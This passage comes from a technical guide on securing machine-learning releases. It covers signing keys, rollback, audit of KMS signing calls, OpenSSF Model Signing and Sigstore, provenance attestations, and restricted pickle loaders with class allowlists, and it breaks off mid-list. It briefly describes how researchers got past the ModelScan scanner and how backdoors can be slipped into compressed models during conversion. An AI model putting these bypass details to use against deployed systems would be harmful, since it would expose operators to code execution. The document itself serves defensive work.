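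The lender may need to return to an earlier version deliberately, for example to version 12 if version 13 rejects every self-employed applicant. If it lowers the minimum to 12, version 13 remains acceptable too. It's better to publish version 12's files as version 14. The version number in the manifest changes, so the release needs a new root digest, statement and signature, but the files and their individual digests stay the same. The lender can then raise the minimum to 14, which blocks version 13.

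This deliberate rollback goes through the same approval as any other release and leaves a signing call in the log. If the release job or the KMS is down, the lender needs an emergency procedure. Two people could approve lowering the minimum to 12 until a set date. This works only if the statement for version 12 hasn't expired, so someone should check that before an emergency happens.

### Replacing and revoking the key

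Even if nobody suspects a problem, the lender should replace its key occasionally, perhaps once a year. The main benefit is practice, since a team that has never replaced a key will be slow to do it after a break-in. The order matters:

1. Create the new key and add its public key to the servers' configuration beside the old one.
2. Confirm that all 200 servers have both.
3. Switch the release job to the new key, and sign the current release again.
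4. When the old signatures have expired, remove the old public key from the servers.
5. Disable the old private key, and delete it later.

If the release job switches to a new key before the servers have the new public key, the servers reject the next release. Automatic rotation can cause the same failure. Azure can create a new version of a key on a schedule, and if the release job always uses the newest version, it will eventually sign with a key whose public key the servers don't have. The lender should either turn off automatic rotation for signing keys or connect it to the distribution of the public key.

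After a suspected break-in, there is no time for the old and new keys to overlap, so the lender should disable the old key at once. This stops new signatures with that key, but servers that check offline will still accept the old ones. The lender then has to compare the current release's files with digests from before the break-in, sign the release with a new key, and send the servers a configuration that contains only the new public key. It also has to check which release each running server has in memory, because removing a key doesn't unload a release.

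Copies of the old public key inside saved server images are easy to miss. A server started from last year's image will trust last year's key. This is a reason to keep the key in configuration that a server fetches at startup, as long as the server is set not to start without the key.

In Azure, an expired key can't sign, but the service still uses it to check signatures until someone disables it. AWS warns that changes in its KMS can take time to reach the whole system, so after withdrawing a permission, the lender should test that signing fails and keep watching the log for signing calls made after the withdrawal.

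### Signing calls that nobody can explain

An attacker who can't copy a signing key may still be able to use it. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders got into the build system and added malicious code to a network-management product, which SolarWinds' normal release process then signed. CoSAI cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys, but the known facts suggest that the intruders didn't need to copy a key. A key-management service wouldn't have prevented the signing, because the request came from the program that was supposed to make it.

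A KMS keeps a record of how its keys are used. AWS customers, for example, can audit every use of a key in CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service. The lender should compare this log with its own list of releases once a month. The people who run the release job should not be able to edit the log.

Suppose the lender published 12 releases last year and the log contains 13 successful signing calls. To find the extra call, someone matches each call to a release. The time and the caller's identity may not be enough, because an attacker who controls the release job uses its identity. For every call, the job should therefore record the root digest, the digest of the statement and the request identifier that AWS returns. The extra call is the one whose identifier is missing from these records.

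There are several harmless explanations. The connection may have failed after AWS created a signature, causing the release job to retry, which AWS allows after certain errors. Someone may have tested the job or renewed an expiry date. Each of these should leave a trace, such as an error message in the job's own log a few seconds before a successful call.

If nobody finds such a trace, the lender has to assume that a valid signature exists for a statement it has never seen, and the safe response is to replace the key. A minimum version gives no protection, because the attacker could have written version 9,999 into the statement. The validity limit in `check_statement` helps a little. If the server refuses expiry dates more than 125 days ahead, one statement can work for at most 125 days, though the attacker chooses when that period begins.

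The lender should also have every server log the root digest of each release it loads. A digest that isn't on the list of releases means someone has already used the extra signature. This second comparison is useful even when the first finds nothing, because the record of signing calls could be incomplete.

An attacker inside the release job could wait for a genuine release and replace its root digest just before the job sends the signing request. The log would still show 12 calls for 12 releases. To detect the replacement, the lender has to compare the signed root digests with those the training job recorded somewhere the release job can't change.

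### Working out which signatures came first

Suppose the lender discovers on 20 March that an attacker has been able to use the signing key since 1 March. The ten releases from before 1 March should be safe, and the lender would like to keep trusting them. But a digital signature doesn't record when someone made it. AWS suggests putting a timestamp in the signed message, which helps honest signers limit how long a signature lasts, but an attacker who can use the key can write any date. A statement dated 15 February could come from the real release job or from the attacker on 10 March, and the lender can't tell which from the signature.

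A *trusted timestamp* solves this. Right after signing, the release job sends a digest of the signature to an independent service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs both with its own key. If the timestamp is dated 15 February, the signature existed on that day, whatever the attacker did in March. The lender still has to date the break-in correctly, because if the attacker got in on 1 February, the release may be malicious even though the timestamp is correct.

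Without timestamps, the lender can rely on its records instead. If the log contains exactly ten signing calls before 1 March, and the list of releases contains ten root digests that match the training job's records, the lender can sign those ten digests again with a new key and reject everything that depends on the old key. This takes ten signing calls and perhaps an afternoon of checking.

A company that publishes tokenizers has a harder time because thousands of users may hold old signed copies, and they can't read the company's KMS log. Withdrawing the key would stop them from verifying the genuine files they already have, but leaving it valid means they may accept the attacker's files. With trusted timestamps, the company can tell users to accept only signatures made before 1 March.

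## Signature formats, signer identity and proof of origin

The lender can use its own format for statements and signatures because it controls both the release job and the servers that check the job's output. A company that publishes tokenizers to thousands of users can't expect them all to install its checking code, so it needs a format that common tools can read and a signer identity that people outside the company can recognize. The lender may want these too, for instance if an outside auditor has to check its releases.

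The main candidate is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which OpenSSF published as a specification in June 2025.

### What an OMS signature contains

An OMS signature is a single JSON file that covers every file in a folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it stays separate from the model, so nobody has to repackage the files. It has three layers. For a folder with the lender's `model.json`, `preprocessing.json` and `schema.json`, they hold the following:

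| Layer, from the inside out | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto statement | The path and digest of each of the three files, and a label for model signatures | Identifies the files |
| DSSE envelope | The statement, its content type and the signature | Ties the signature to the statement and its type |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope and the material for checking it, such as a certificate | Lets standard tools check the signature |

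in-toto is a standard for statements about software. A statement identifies files by their digests and makes a claim about them. In an OMS signature, the claim is only that these files make up the model, but the same structure can describe how someone built them.

DSSE stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. The signer signs a string that contains the content type and the statement, each preceded by its length in bytes. For a 700-byte statement, the string begins like this:

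```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 700 {"_type": …
```

If the lender's key also signs refund orders, which are JSON files too, an attacker might get the lender to sign one that could also pass as a release statement. The release servers will reject it if both programs use DSSE with different content types, because the signature covers the type. The lengths mark where the type ends and the statement begins, so nobody can move characters from one to the other. The envelope also stores the statement's exact bytes, so a verifier doesn't have to reconstruct the original spacing or order of entries.

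The contents of the outer layer, the bundle, depend on how the team signed. According to Red Hat, the bundle contains a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with details of a public log entry. If it contains a public key, the server should ignore that key and use the copy in its own configuration.

### Signing the lender's folder

With Sigstore's `model-signing` tool, the lender can sign the folder `release` and check it with two commands:

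```
model_signing sign key release --private_key key.priv \
    --signature credit-model.sig
model_signing verify key release --public_key key.pub \
    --signature credit-model.sig
```

The second command checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the digests. It rejects extra files unless the user adds `--ignore_unsigned_files`, an option the lender should avoid. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0 had a serious bug that could make the command report success after a failed check, so a deployment script would have continued. Version 1.0.1 fixed this.

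In this example, the private key is an ordinary file. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) also supports certificates, keyless signing and PKCS #11, a standard interface to devices that hold keys, but it lists no option for connecting directly to a KMS. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview version from April 2026, offers the same choices. To use its KMS key, the lender needs a PKCS #11 module, a driver that passes the tool's requests to the service. The key must use the P-256, P-384 or P-521 curve, so an RSA key won't work. The release job also needs permission to read the public key, because the tool reads it while signing.

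Sigstore also has a more general library that connects directly to cloud key-management services (KMS) and supports RSA. Alternatively, the release job can build the statement and envelope itself, hash the DSSE string once and send the digest to the KMS.

If the lender keeps its own format, it should reproduce these properties:

- The signature covers a complete list of files, and the signer and verifier use the same rules for links and ignored files.
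- The signed bytes include a content type and a format version.
- The signature file contains the exact signed bytes, or another file stores them unchanged.
- The public key and algorithm come from the verifier's configuration.

The lender's existing statement lacks only the content type and format version, but it includes the release's name, environment, version and expiry date, for which OMS has no standard fields. The specification allows custom fields, but Maruseac and colleagues say support for them is still to come. A server that checks only the OMS signature would therefore accept last year's release. The lender can solve this by putting the four values in a file, `release.json`, in the folder before signing it. The server reads this file after checking the signature and before loading anything else.

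### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore also offers *keyless signing*, which does use a key, but only for a few minutes. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how it works:

1. The release job logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub or Google, and receives a token that states its identity.
2. It creates a temporary key pair and signs its identity with the private key, to prove that it holds that key.
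3. It sends the token, the public key and the proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the public key to the identity, typically for ten minutes.
4. It signs the statement and sends a record of the signature, with the certificate, to Rekor, a public log. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry.
5. It saves the certificate, the signature and the proof in the bundle. It no longer needs the private key and can delete it.

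Someone who steals the private key the next day can't use it, because the key's certificate has expired. Users can still check the signature years later, because the log entry, like a trusted timestamp, shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

Rekor arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*, which combines their hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is *H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*)). To prove that the log contains the third entry, Rekor supplies *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*), and the verifier combines them with *c* to recompute the root. For a log with a billion entries, such a proof contains only about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If Rekor later deleted an entry, the root would change, and anyone who compared the new log with an earlier root could detect the change.

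Signing and verification take little extra time. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, signing and logging added about half a second to the hashing time, and verification added about 6 milliseconds.

A KMS key and keyless signing compare as follows:

| | KMS key | Keyless signing |
|---|---|---|
| What the team has to guard | Permission to use the key | The account or job that can log in as the signer |
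| What outsiders can see | Nothing, unless the team publishes it | The signer's identity, the time and a digest |
| Can servers check offline? | Yes, with the public key | Yes, with Sigstore's current public keys and certificates |
| Services needed for signing | The KMS | The identity provider, Fulcio and Rekor |
| Who can discover misuse? | People with access to the KMS log | Anyone who watches the public log |

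For the lender, a KMS key is the better choice. Only its own servers and perhaps an auditor check the releases, and competitors could use a public log to see how often it changes its credit model. A company can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but then it has to maintain a certificate authority and a log.

The tokenizer company gains more from the public log. Suppose an attacker takes over its release job for an hour and signs one malicious tokenizer. Users' software requires proof of a log entry, so the attacker can't keep the signature secret. Anyone can compare the log with the company's published versions and find the extra entry. Users can also tell from the log which signatures predate the break-in.

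But the log doesn't block the malicious tokenizer, and users may install it before anyone checks the log. If the company checks once a day, the attack can go unnoticed for up to a day. Sigstore asks signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity, but its documentation for version 1.1.1 describes a monitoring program as still in development.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also suggest that a model hub could act as the identity provider and sign uploads by default. Signing would then take almost no effort, but anyone who stole a publisher's upload token might be able to get valid signatures. They cite a 2023 discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens. Hub-based signing would still reveal changes made after the upload.

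### Naming the expected signer

Anyone with a Google account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate. An attacker who alters the lender's scaler can therefore sign the release under their own name, and the signature, certificate and log entry will all be valid. The server will reject the release only if its trust policy, which defines the signers it accepts, doesn't include the attacker.

Sigstore's tool therefore asks for the expected identity and its provider when it verifies a keyless signature. The provider matters because a careless one might issue tokens for email addresses without checking who owns them. For an automated job on GitHub, the identity includes the organization, the repository, the workflow file (which tells GitHub what to run) and the branch. How much of it the server checks determines who can get a release accepted:

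| The server accepts | Who can sign an acceptable release |
|---|---|
| Any valid Sigstore signature | Anyone with an account at a supported provider |
| Any workflow in the lender's organization | Anyone who can run a workflow in one of its repositories |
| The release workflow on any branch | Anyone who can push a branch to that repository |
| The release workflow on the main branch | Someone who can change the main branch or take over the job |
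| One engineer's email address | Whoever controls that account, even after the engineer leaves |

The fourth rule is best for the lender, provided changes to the main branch need a second person's approval. If the lender renames its organization, it should update the rule at once, because an attacker who registered the old name could recreate the repository, workflow and branch, and might get certificates with the same identity.

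CoSAI recommends checking the signer's identity before the files. But an identity rule accepts every release the same workflow has ever signed, so the lender still needs a minimum version. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) also treats an expected digest and an allowed signer as separate protections.

### When the signer is wrong or dishonest

A signature from the right workflow, like any other signature, doesn't show that the release's contents are correct. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention a real case of interference with training, for which ByteDance fired an intern, according to press reports in October 2024.

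Conversion creates the same problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines compressed language models, which third parties often make from the original developer's weights. A dishonest party can add a backdoor during conversion and sign the result, and the signature will be valid. To show that the compressed model comes from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the digests.

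Publishers rarely provide enough information for this. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded repositories with models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None of the 198 they could assess recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

They also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had released the inputs. The information on the model pages was enough to reproduce only one. After they supplied a compiler setting and the storage type of each array, seven matched exactly on a computer with an x86 processor, the usual kind in servers. They didn't find the right environment for the eighth, which came from an older version of the software.

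One input to the conversion, a calibration file, resembles a preprocessing artifact. It contains statistics that a program computed by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this file from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the compressed model. Publishers therefore need to keep and sign the original calibration file, not just describe how to make it.

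The lender's scaler is much easier to reproduce. Two separate jobs can compute the mean and standard deviation from the same table, and the release job can sign only if the results match. An attacker then has to control both jobs or change the table. The comparison should allow a tiny difference, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the results match, the lender signs one of the two files and uses only that one.

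### Recording how an artifact was made

A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement about how a file was produced. The best-known format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software builds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this format records the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters and the digests of dependencies. Like OMS, it uses in-toto statements and DSSE envelopes.

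For the lender's `preprocessing.json`, the attestation and the matching rules could look like this:

| Recorded fact | Example | Rule before release |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The company's training service | No files from laptops |
| Instructions | Commit of the training script | The commit is on the reviewed main branch |
| Parameters | Fill missing values with the mean | The value matches the approved configuration |
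| Inputs | Digests of the applicant table and libraries | The table and libraries are on the approved list |

Suppose a colleague fits the scaler to the wrong table and gets a debt mean of 0.50. An ordinary signature on the scaler file would still be valid, but the file would fail the last rule because the table's digest isn't on the list.

The rules are useful only if the attestation is true. If the training script writes its own attestation, a malicious script can falsely record that it used the approved table. The training service should therefore write the attestation and sign it with a key that the script can't access, although an attacker who controls the service could still sign a false one.

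A malicious library would also pass the rules if the lender had approved it before anyone discovered the problem. After the discovery, a lender with 365 nightly releases could search their attestations for the library's digest and rebuild only the affected releases.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more private way to record training data. The trainer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to all the records and can later prove whether a particular record is among them without revealing the others. However, a dishonest trainer could commit to one dataset and train on another. Other proofs can show that a model was trained on certain data, but Meiklejohn and colleagues find that none has yet scaled to large models with reasonable overhead.

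### What each CoSAI maturity level adds

CoSAI divides model signing into three maturity levels. At level 1, a signature ties a model's files to their creator. Level 2 adds signed links between a model and its dependencies, such as an earlier model or a dataset. At level 3, attestations also describe the development process and the model's properties, such as a test score, and automatic rules decide whether to accept the model.

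The lender's examples show what each level would achieve in practice:

| What happens | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker edits the scaler in the artifact store | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A converter changes the debt mean, then signs | Misses | Identifies the original for comparison | Stops if the rules require a matching second conversion |
| A colleague uses the wrong table | Misses | Records which table | Stops if the rules name the approved table |
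| Someone trains with an unreviewed script | Misses | Misses | Stops if the rules require a reviewed script |
| An attacker alters the table before its approval | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| An attacker controls the service that writes the attestations | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Level 1 is the obvious place to start, because it stops tampering in storage with one signature per release. Level 2 mostly helps people investigate incidents. Level 3 can prevent more attacks and mistakes, but only those that someone has written a rule for. Collecting detailed attestations without ever checking them is less secure than checking a simple signature at every start.

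CoSAI expects companies at different levels to work together, and recommends accepting less information from a partner that offers only basic signatures. But if the lender's servers assume that a missing attestation means a less advanced partner, an attacker can delete the attestation. The lender should therefore decide in advance what each supplier must provide. For example, it could accept an outside tokenizer with only a signature but always require provenance for its own scaler.

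The `model-signing` tool currently covers level 1. A separate Sigstore project generates SLSA provenance for models on GitHub and Google Cloud, and CoSAI describes support for this provenance in `model-signing` as a future goal.

### How many publishers sign

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. In an account published by CoSAI, NVIDIA says that every model published in its NGC catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* gives the date as July 2025. The March date is plausible even though version 1.0 of the signing tool came out in April, because Sigstore later added support for older signatures already in production use. IBM also gives instructions for checking signatures on its Granite models.

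Signing has been rare on public hubs. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that under 2% of models were signed, based on that study and one from 2024. Both figures are old and count signatures on Git commits, which publishers make with their own long-lived keys. There appears to be no published count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face.

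Commit signatures were also hard for outsiders to check. Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the verification label on the Hugging Face website. A user who did the same would be trusting the hub, and an independent signature should make that trust unnecessary.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python libraries, had similar trouble with an older kind of signature. Few publishers used it, users couldn't verify many of the signatures, and PyPI dropped it in 2023. It adopted Sigstore attestations in November 2024.

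Signatures protect users only if someone checks them, and Kliukovkin reports that checking is still a manual step on the systems that download and run models. He has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, but the KServe project was still reviewing the design in July 2026. The checks need not slow delivery much if the model is hashed as it downloads, which added less than 0.1% to the delivery time in his tests. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

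## Building and enforcing a class allowlist

If an attacker adds code to a pickle file before the lender signs it, the signature is still valid, and every server that loads the file runs the code. A restricted loader can stop most such code by refusing any class or function that isn't on the allowlist.

The lender needs a class allowlist only for artifacts it can't yet move to JSON or another data-only format. The list belongs in the server's reviewed source code. If it came with the release, an attacker who altered the scaler before signing could also add an entry to the list.

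### Refusing a callable before Python imports it

When a pickle file names a class or function, Python's unpickler passes the name to a method called `find_class`. According to Python's documentation, the standard version of this method imports the module if necessary and returns the object, but a subclass can replace it:

```python
import io
import pickle

class ListedUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
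    def __init__(self, data, allowed):
        super().__init__(io.BytesIO(data))
        self.allowed = allowed

    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) not in self.allowed:
            raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"not allowed: {module}.{name}")
        return self.allowed[module, name]
```

Here `allowed` is a dictionary that maps each name permitted in a file to its class or function. The server's own code has already imported these classes and functions, so `find_class` never imports anything for the file.

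The earlier toy `IncomeScaler` file refers to the function `build_scaler`. With an empty allowlist, `ListedUnpickler(saved, {}).load()` stops with the error "not allowed: \_\_main\_\_.build_scaler", and the message "build_scaler is running" never appears. The unpickler raises the error at the STACK_GLOBAL instruction, before REDUCE can call the function. A file of plain numbers, text and lists still loads because it doesn't refer to any callables.

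The loader checks each name only when it reaches it in the file. If a file calls three permitted functions and then names a forbidden one, the three calls will have run before the loader refuses the file. The server should therefore treat a refusal as a failed start. It shouldn't catch the error and try the next file in the same process.

### Tracing an artifact without loading it

To find out which names the list needs, the lender can fit the preprocessing steps on a clean machine with reviewed code, save them, and read the names from the file. Suppose it saves a dictionary with two entries: a `Pipeline` of the imputer and scaler for income, and the encoder for employment type. Python's `pickletools` module can go through the file's instructions without executing them:

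```python
import pickletools
from collections import deque

def list_callables(path):
    memo, found = {}, set()
    last_two = deque([None, None], maxlen=2)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        for op, arg, _ in pickletools.genops(f):
            if op.name == "FRAME":
                continue
            if op.name == "MEMOIZE":
                memo[len(memo)] = last_two[1]
                continue
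            if op.name == "STACK_GLOBAL":
                found.add(tuple(last_two))
            if op.name in ("BINGET", "LONG_BINGET"):
                arg = memo[arg]
            last_two.append(arg)
    return sorted(found)
```

STACK_GLOBAL takes a module name and a callable's name from the stack, so the function stores the last two values. It also needs the memo, because a file that mentions a module twice may store its name only once. The function expects a file saved with `protocol=4`, a pickle format supported since Python 3.4. The function is reliable only for files the lender made itself, since an attacker could arrange the stack to make it return wrong results.

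With NumPy 2, the trace should find nine names:

| Callable | What the genuine file does with it |
|---|---|
| `sklearn.pipeline.Pipeline` | Creates an empty object and fills in its attributes |
| `sklearn.impute._base.SimpleImputer` | The same |
| `sklearn.preprocessing._data.StandardScaler` | The same |
| `sklearn.preprocessing._encoders.OneHotEncoder` | The same |
| `numpy.ndarray` | Passes it to `_reconstruct` as the type of array to make |
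| `numpy.float64` | Stores it as the encoder's output type |
| `numpy.dtype` | Calls it to describe a kind of number or text |
| `numpy._core.multiarray._reconstruct` | Calls it to make an empty array |
| `numpy._core.multiarray.scalar` | Calls it to make a single number |

Someone then has to review each name. A useful checklist comes from Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, which describes a tool with its own reviewed list. A safe import must meet four conditions:

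- It can't run code or lead to code running, whether the code is Python source, a shell command or anything else.
- It can't read or change the attributes or items of other objects.
- It can't import other objects or find ones that are already in memory.
- It can't start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

Python's built-in `getattr` looks harmless but fails the second condition because it can fetch a dangerous function from a permitted object. NumPy's `load` fails the fourth because it can open a pickle when `allow_pickle=True`.

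The nine names become the dictionary for the loader:

```python
import numpy as np
from numpy._core.multiarray import _reconstruct, scalar
from sklearn.impute import SimpleImputer
from sklearn.pipeline import Pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import OneHotEncoder, StandardScaler

ALLOWED = {
    ("sklearn.pipeline", "Pipeline"): Pipeline,
    ("sklearn.impute._base", "SimpleImputer"): SimpleImputer,
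    ("sklearn.preprocessing._data", "StandardScaler"): StandardScaler,
    ("sklearn.preprocessing._encoders", "OneHotEncoder"): OneHotEncoder,
    ("numpy", "ndarray"): np.ndarray,
    ("numpy", "float64"): np.float64,
    ("numpy", "dtype"): np.dtype,
    ("numpy._core.multiarray", "_reconstruct"): _reconstruct,
    ("numpy._core.multiarray", "scalar"): scalar,
}
```

### Why a whole module is too much

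Permitting every name that starts with `sklearn.` is risky, though the rule would be shorter than a list of individual classes and would survive most updates. Scikit-learn also contains functions that download datasets and read folders, and a pickle file could then call any of them with arguments the attacker chooses.

Imports inside a module make the problem worse, because newer versions of the pickle format accept dotted names, which can reach an imported module through the one that imports it. Kellas and colleagues used this to get past ModelScan, a model scanner from Protect AI, by reaching the function that runs system commands through a PyTorch module that imports Python's `os` module. The scanner treated the name as part of a permitted module and reported nothing. An exact match on both the module and the callable's name stops this, because the longer dotted name isn't in the dictionary.

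### Functions, classes and their arguments

A permitted function runs with whatever arguments the file supplies. `find_class` receives only the name, so it can't distinguish a call that creates an array of three numbers from one that creates an array too large for the server's memory. On a Python mailing list, one user asked for a second hook that would receive each callable together with its arguments, and Steven (2020) replied by asking for a proof of concept.

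Allowing a class is usually less risky than allowing a function, because pickle normally restores an instance without running the class's `__init__` method. Reviewers still have to read some of the class's code. Loading runs `__new__`, which creates the instance, and `__setstate__`, if the class defines it, which restores the attributes. Python's documentation says loading may also run the methods that read and set attributes. A file can also call an allowed class like a function, which does run `__init__`, and `find_class` doesn't prevent this.

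The attributes can also cause problems later. scikit-learn's `FunctionTransformer` stores a function and calls it on every record, so permitting that class is safe only if every function on the list is safe to call with applicants' data. `Pipeline`'s `memory` setting can name a folder for cached results, and joblib may read pickles from that folder if someone fits the pipeline again. The lender's server never fits anything, so it can reject any pipeline whose `memory` isn't `None`.

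### Nested loads

A restricted loader protects the server only if it reads everything in the file. With joblib, it does not read the contents of arrays that hold Python objects instead of plain numbers.

The lender's encoder keeps its categories as an object array if the employment types came from a table that stores text as Python strings. joblib writes numeric arrays as raw bytes but saves an object array as a separate pickle inside the file, which it reads back with the ordinary `pickle.load`. If a team subclasses joblib's unpickler and overrides `find_class`, it can block every forbidden name in the outer file, but the inner pickle can still call anything. joblib's documentation lists three parameters for the public `joblib.load` function, and none of them sets an allowlist.

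The simplest fix is to save the artifact with plain pickle, which puts the contents of an object array in the same stream of instructions, where `find_class` checks them. This also makes tracing possible, because `pickletools` would misread the raw numbers that sit between the pickle instructions in a joblib file.

Other libraries have the same problem. NumPy array files can contain pickled objects, which *read_array* has rejected by default since a security report in 2019. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a restricted loader for part of a saved training state. Such a file can name a PyTorch function that starts a second load, so NVIDIA provides a replacement function that runs the second load in PyTorch's restricted mode. The lender's dictionary could make the same kind of substitution, because it can return a different object from the one a name normally refers to.

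Reading the source of nine callables is manageable, but a test is a useful second check. Python's standard `find_class` raises an *auditing event*, a signal that a program can watch for. `ListedUnpickler` replaces that method and never calls the original, so the event appears only when some other unpickler is at work:

```python
import sys

def refuse_other_unpicklers(event, args):
    if event == "pickle.find_class":
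        raise RuntimeError(f"a second unpickler asked for {args}")

sys.addaudithook(refuse_other_unpicklers)
```

If the lender adds this hook to a test program, loads the artifact and makes some predictions, any hidden ordinary load that names a callable will cause an error. The hook affects the whole process and can't be removed, so on a production server it could break libraries that use pickle for other purposes.

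### Keeping the list correct

Names in pickle files change when libraries do. Several of the nine come from modules whose names begin with an underscore, which marks them as internal, and their developers may move them at any time. These changes would each make the loader refuse a genuine file:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn 0.22 | `sklearn.preprocessing.data` | `sklearn.preprocessing._data` |
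| NumPy 2 | `numpy.core.multiarray` | `numpy._core.multiarray` |
| Python 3.14, which saves in format version 5 by default | `_reconstruct` for most arrays | `_frombuffer`, from another NumPy module |

The lender can avoid the last one by continuing to save with `protocol=4`. For the NumPy change, it can map both names to the same function in the dictionary.

Before an upgrade, the lender should run the same tests with the old and the new set of libraries:

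1. Trace a newly fitted artifact and compare its names with the list. A new name stops the build until someone has reviewed it.
2. Load the artifact with the restricted loader and compare its output with that of the original steps.
3. Load a file that names a harmless unlisted function, such as one that prints a line. The loader must raise an error, and the line must not appear.

If an old file loads under the new libraries, that shows only that the names match. The lender should still refit the steps after the upgrade, and remove the old names from the allowlist once no server needs them.

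A refusal in production is worth investigating because it may mean that someone updated a library without updating the list, or that someone tampered with the file. A program that automatically adds missing names to the list would load the file in either case.

### Three ready-made lists

PyTorch, skops and Fickling, the tool from Trail of Bits, each supply a list that somebody else maintains:

| | PyTorch's `weights_only` loader | skops | Fickling |
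|---|---|---|---|
| Files it loads | PyTorch's pickle-based files | skops files | Pickle files |
| Permitted from the start | What plain arrays of weights need, and some simple types | Nearly all scikit-learn estimators, NumPy's number types and many mathematical functions | Harmless imports found in popular models |
| How to see unlisted names before loading | `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` | `get_untrusted_types` | `pickletools`, or Fickling's own scan |
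| How to add a name | `add_safe_globals` or `safe_globals` | The `trusted` argument | A custom entry in the list |

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that `weights_only` has been the default since version 2.6 and that this loader can't import anything while it reads a file. Users can add callables to the allowlist for the whole program or, with `safe_globals`, for one block of code, which is safer when only one file needs them. The function that finds names not on the allowlist can miss some, because it reads the file without running it and some types are created only during loading. NumPy's number types are an example, and their names also differ before and after NumPy 1.25.

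When PyTorch's loader rejects a file, the first option in its error message is to turn the restriction off if the source is trusted, and an engineer in a hurry may well do so without checking the source. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` keeps the restriction on throughout the program, even where the code turns it off. The restriction doesn't prevent denial of service, and PyTorch warns that a malicious file might still corrupt memory.

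For the lender's pipeline, skops is the closest fit. The risk lies in how people use its `trusted` argument, which lists additional types for the loader to accept. The example in the skops guide gets the list of untrusted types from the file and passes the whole list back to the loader. The guide says the types in its example are safe and warns readers not to do this without checking. A deployment script that did this unattended would approve any type. The script should instead contain a fixed list and fail when the file contains an untrusted type that isn't on it.

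The skops changelog shows how much work a trusted list takes. Version 0.14 added internal types that scikit-learn's gradient-boosting models need, so that users no longer had to approve them. Version 0.15 removed two types that store decision trees, because skops checks the type of such an object but not the raw numbers inside it, and a tree with an invalid index can crash the server when it makes a prediction. The same release also fixed flaws in the check itself. A lender that uses skops with tree-based models therefore had to review its own list after both releases.

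Trail of Bits built Fickling's allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face. Most of the files used the same few imports, and the team added the ones its reviewers judged harmless. A single line at the start of a Python program makes the pickle module check every import against the list.

In the company's test, Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and correctly passed 99% of the clean ones. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, and the team made the malicious ones by injecting payloads into those same files. The 100% detection rate is close to what one would expect, since an injected payload normally needs an import that no reviewer would have approved. An attacker who knew the list would try to build a payload from permitted imports only, and the test provides little evidence about whether Fickling would catch it. The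 99% figure may also be too high for less popular libraries, because the list comes from popular models.

When attacks are rare, even a filter that blocks only 1% of clean models will raise mostly false alarms. MalHug found about one malicious model in 7,700. At that rate, the filter would raise about 77 false alarms for every malicious model it caught, and each false alarm would tempt somebody to switch the filter off.

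### How often a fixed list gets in the way

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories. They also measured how often PyTorch's default allowlist would block such files. Of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle, they could download and trace the files in 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one file referenced a callable that PyTorch's loader refuses by default. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

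The refused files used only 36 different callables outside PyTorch's list, many of them from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Adding a few of these to the list would therefore help with many files, but each user has to decide which ones are safe.

Some library developers avoid the decision by switching off the restriction for everyone. Flair, a library for analyzing text, does this because its models use callables that PyTorch doesn't permit. Hugging Face's scanner flagged some imports as suspicious in a Flair model with more than a million downloads, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and Flair's source code to establish that it was harmless.

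### PickleBall's two lists

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to spare users this work by deriving an allowlist from a library's source code. The user specifies the class of model they expect, and PickleBall determines what a genuine file of that class needs. It produces a list of callables the file may import and a shorter list of those it may call.

The analysis starts with the expected class and follows two rules:

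1. If the class defines `__reduce__`, put the callable that this method returns on both lists. Then analyze the types of its arguments and of any saved state.
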